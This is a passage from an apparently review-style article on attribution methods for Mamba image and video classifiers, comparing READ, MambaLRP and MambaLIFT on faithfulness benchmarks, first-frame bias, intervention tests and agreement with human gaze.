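Mabrok and Zafari applied the method to mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells. In deeper layers, the scores concentrated on fewer patches, such as those along the border of a lesion, and varied with the scan direction. The score ignores what a patch contains and which class the model predicted, and later layers can cancel a patch's effect, so Mabrok and Zafari's description of the method as "faithful by construction" is too strong. They did not test the maps by masking the highlighted patches, and their evidence is that the maps look medically sensible.

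### Tracing a video prediction from the read-out

VideoMamba puts its classification token at the start of the sequence, so the forward scan gives it no information about the clip. In each layer, all of that information comes from the backward scan, which processes the first frame last. If the state keeps 99.9% of its content at each step, content from the first frame reaches the token almost intact, while content from the last of 16 frames shrinks to about 5%.

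In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) explain VideoMamba's predictions from this single read-out position. Storing all the matrices for a 16-frame clip would take 56 gigabytes per layer, but the explanation needs only one row of each. For each channel, they multiply the weights in this row by the content at each position of the scan. The products add up exactly to the recurrence's output at the classification token, excluding the token's direct shortcut.

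They then correct for the convolution, which mixes four tokens into each scan position and displaces the map by an average of 1.16 patches. The correction returns each position's credit to those tokens in proportion to the size of the convolution weights. It worked better than shifting the whole map by one patch. Blurring the weights made the results worse, so the gain did not come from smoothing, a possibility that Wolf and colleagues' test of the convolution had left open. However, shuffling the weights among channels made no difference on one dataset, so the correction seems to capture the typical displacement rather than each channel's exact mixture.

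The final normalisation requires another correction. Before classifying, the model divides the token's vector by its overall size, so only the vector's direction affects the prediction. If the vector is $(4,3)$ and a patch adds $(0.4,0.3)$, the vector gets longer but doesn't turn, so the class score stays the same. Projecting the addition onto a class direction of $(1,0)$ would still credit the patch with 0.4. Trędowicz and colleagues instead use the gradient of the normalised score, averaged over the change that each layer makes. They average because the changes are large, with the first layer shifting the vector by 97% of its length.

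The accounting is exact only within each layer. To get a score for the whole model, Trędowicz and colleagues add the layers' contributions as if each reached the classifier unchanged, which is a first-order approximation. The method also credits the position where a layer found the content, even if a lower layer had brought it there from another patch. To produce the published maps, the method then keeps only the 96 most important channels in each layer and suppresses positions where contributions cancel. If a position has contributions of 5 and −4, for example, the method multiplies their sum by $(1/9)^2$.

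### Results on three video datasets

Trędowicz and colleagues tested the maps by restoring the highest-ranked parts of a masked clip and by removing them from a complete one. Their score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second, so higher is better. Something-Something v2 contains simple hand movements, Kinetics-400 contains everyday actions, and COIN contains step-by-step tasks. Two controls ignore the content of the clip: one always highlights the centre, and the other is random. These are the results for the small version of VideoMamba, ranking either whole frames or individual patches across all frames:

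| Ranked parts and dataset | READ | MambaLRP | Integrated gradients | Centre | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, Something-Something v2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.081 | −0.010 | −0.025 |
| Frames, Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.074 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| Frames, COIN | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.138 | −0.003 | −0.018 |
| Patches, Something-Something v2 | 0.390 | 0.474 | 0.217 | 0.100 | −0.031 |
| Patches, Kinetics-400 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.245 | 0.053 | −0.029 |
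| Patches, COIN | 0.547 | 0.610 | 0.265 | 0.006 | −0.032 |

READ did far better than the controls, so the row at the read-out contains information about what the model used. MambaLRP ranked patches better than READ on every dataset and with all three model sizes. READ ranked frames better than MambaLRP on Kinetics and COIN with the two larger models, but not with the smallest.

READ's main practical advantage is that it uses less memory. On the largest model, a version that processes one layer at a time needed 0.06 gigabytes more than an ordinary prediction, compared with 7 gigabytes more for a fast implementation of MambaLRP. The two took about the same time.

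Trędowicz and colleagues left the attention maps of Ali and colleagues out of their comparison because of the memory they would need. Keeping only the row at the read-out would avoid this, but they argue that the comparison would not be independent, since READ computes the same row. However, rollout also multiplies the maps of successive layers, and it can do so without storing the matrices. Testing rollout would help show how much READ gains from its corrections and how much it loses by ignoring how content moves between layers.

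COIN also records when each step of a task takes place. READ's highest-ranked frame fell within the recorded step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on the model, compared with about half for a random choice. With 300 clips, 53% is not clearly better than chance. The share of positive relevance that fell within the step was more convincing, at about 60% for all three models.

### A bias towards the first frame

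On Kinetics with the small model, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67% of clips and READ in 28%, compared with 6% if the top rank were spread evenly over the frames. On Something-Something v2, the figures were 36% for MambaLRP and 7% for READ. Trędowicz and colleagues also applied both methods to predictions for clips of pure noise. For Something-Something v2, MambaLRP's frame scores fell steadily from the first frame to the last (a correlation of −0.72), while READ's showed almost no trend (0.07).

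The READ paper describes the preference for the first frame as a bias that the other methods inherit from the scan order. But if the model itself depends more on the first frame, a faithful method should show this. On Something-Something v2, MambaLRP had the stronger preference and still ranked frames better, so avoiding the preference evidently isn't enough to make a method more faithful. READ also reduces the preference deliberately, by dividing each frame's score by the square root of how much *could* reach the read-out from that frame.

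### When the gate carries the prediction

Trędowicz and colleagues also ran one clip through the model while fixing some of its internal quantities at their values from a different clip. When they fixed the gates, the model predicted the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something v2 and 92% on Kinetics. When they fixed the step sizes and the write and read coefficients, it did so in at most 2% of pairs.

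They see this as support for their method, which includes the gate as a fixed factor, but it also reveals a serious limit. Suppose the model processes a violin clip using the gates from a tennis clip, and predicts tennis. READ would still divide each recurrence's output exactly, but it would attribute all of it to patches from the violin clip. The information about tennis came through the gates, and the map doesn't show which patches determined them.

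The other coefficients also mattered. Replacing them lowered the correlation between the model's class scores and the original ones from 1 to about 0.3. A sensible prediction apparently depends on these coefficients matching the clip's content, even though they carry little information about the class. The experiment used only 40 pairs of clips per dataset, but the effects were large.

### Dividing credit among scans and mechanisms

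Kakati and Puhan do include the coefficients. Their method for VMamba, MambaLIFT, compares the model's score for an image with its score for a reference, usually an average over four images of random noise. It divides the difference among the patches, and also among the layers, scan directions and mechanisms such as content, selection and memory.

The amount written to the state is the product of the step size, the write coefficient and the content. Suppose the step size rises from 1 for the reference to 2 for the image, the content rises from 0 to 3, and the write coefficient stays at 1. The product then rises from 0 to 6. Changing the content alone would raise the product by 3, and the other 3 requires both changes. MambaLIFT splits this shared part equally, giving 4.5 to the content and 1.5 to the step size. A method that froze the coefficients at their values for the image would give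 all 6 to the content.

The scan directions can contribute in opposite ways. In the first layer's explanation of a photograph of elephants, the forward row scan counted mainly against the predicted class and the other three scans mainly for it. Maps restricted to one direction had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.77 with the complete map. The combined matrix shows only the sum, so it can hide opposing contributions.

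Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT with MambaLRP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs not used for tuning, with the same kind of masking score as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. When they filled the masked areas with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller VMamba model. On the larger model, MambaLIFT scored 3.81 and MambaLRP 3.72.

This advantage nearly disappeared when a blurred version of the image replaced the masked pixels. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller model and from −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger one. By criteria set beforehand, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent to it on the larger one. Accounting for the coefficients therefore improved pixel ranking modestly at most, and it took much longer. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT took about 8.7 seconds per image when the four references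 ran one after another, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

### Exact accounts that fail to predict interventions

Although MambaLIFT's credits add up to the difference they explain almost to machine precision, they depend heavily on the reference image. Replacing the average-colour reference with a black one gave an equally exact explanation, but the rank correlation between the two maps was only 0.11.

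Kakati and Puhan also tested whether the credit given to a mechanism predicts what happens when they reset it. In one layer at a time, they returned a mechanism to its value for the reference and measured how far the class score fell. With the noise references, the rank correlation between credit and effect was 0.29 for content, −0.09 for selection and −0.11 for memory. They then stopped the recurrences in all layers from carrying forward any difference from the reference:

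| Reference | Credit given to memory | Fall in the score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30% | −29% |
| Average colour | 10% | −25% |
| Blurred image | 56% | 15% |

Both columns are percentages of the score difference being explained. A negative fall means the score rose. With noise as the reference, memory therefore received almost a third of the credit even though the score was higher without it.

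For tiny changes, credits and effects agreed to within about 0.1%, so the accounting is correct and the disagreement comes from the size of the intervention. Resetting one mechanism changes how the others act, and no fixed division of credit can include all of these changes. The mechanisms may also combine badly when one comes from the image and another from noise. Kakati and Puhan conclude that their decomposition does not establish causes. The masking results are still good evidence about pixels because they test a ranking of image regions, not the division of credit among mechanisms.

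### Object outlines and human gaze

Two other studies compare Mamba image models with what people see in a picture, so they mainly test plausibility. Yang and colleagues use feature maps, which compare the classification token with each patch. They measure how well a map's values separate the object from the background in about 12,000 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, using AUC (where 0.5 is chance).

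Softmax attention gave the clearest maps, followed by Mamba-2 and then linear attention. Classification accuracy with the same features followed the same order, at 78.2%, 78.1% and 74.7%. These maps show how similar the token and the patches are after processing, but not how much each patch contributed. The score also treats highlighting the background the same as highlighting the object, because it replaces any value below 0.5 with one minus that value, so 0.2 becomes 0.8. Values in the early layers were below 0.5 before this conversion.

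A centre control would be useful in such comparisons. Trędowicz and colleagues used one on videos from Something-Something v2 in which people had marked the hands and objects. Its highest point fell inside a marked box in 70% of frames, compared with 90% for MambaLRP and 81% for READ.

In the eye-tracking comparison by Stefani and colleagues, Vision Mamba's maps for chest X-rays scored 0.82 and 0.87 on two measures of overlap with a radiologist's gaze, but their correlation with it was −0.01. They take this to mean that the model's attention fell in the right region but was distributed differently within it. An almost uniform map could produce similar figures. If a radiologist's gaze is split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four parts of an image, a map that gives each part 25% scores 0.89 on the second measure without singling out any region.

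The Mamba model also classified only 64% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 81% for a vision transformer. Stefani and colleagues set negative relevance to zero before the comparison, so the Mamba model's maps leave out evidence against the predicted class. A second version of the transformer, with most of its layers frozen during training, matched the radiologist's gaze better than the first version did (0.65 against 0.48 on the first measure) but classified only 74% of the X-rays correctly.
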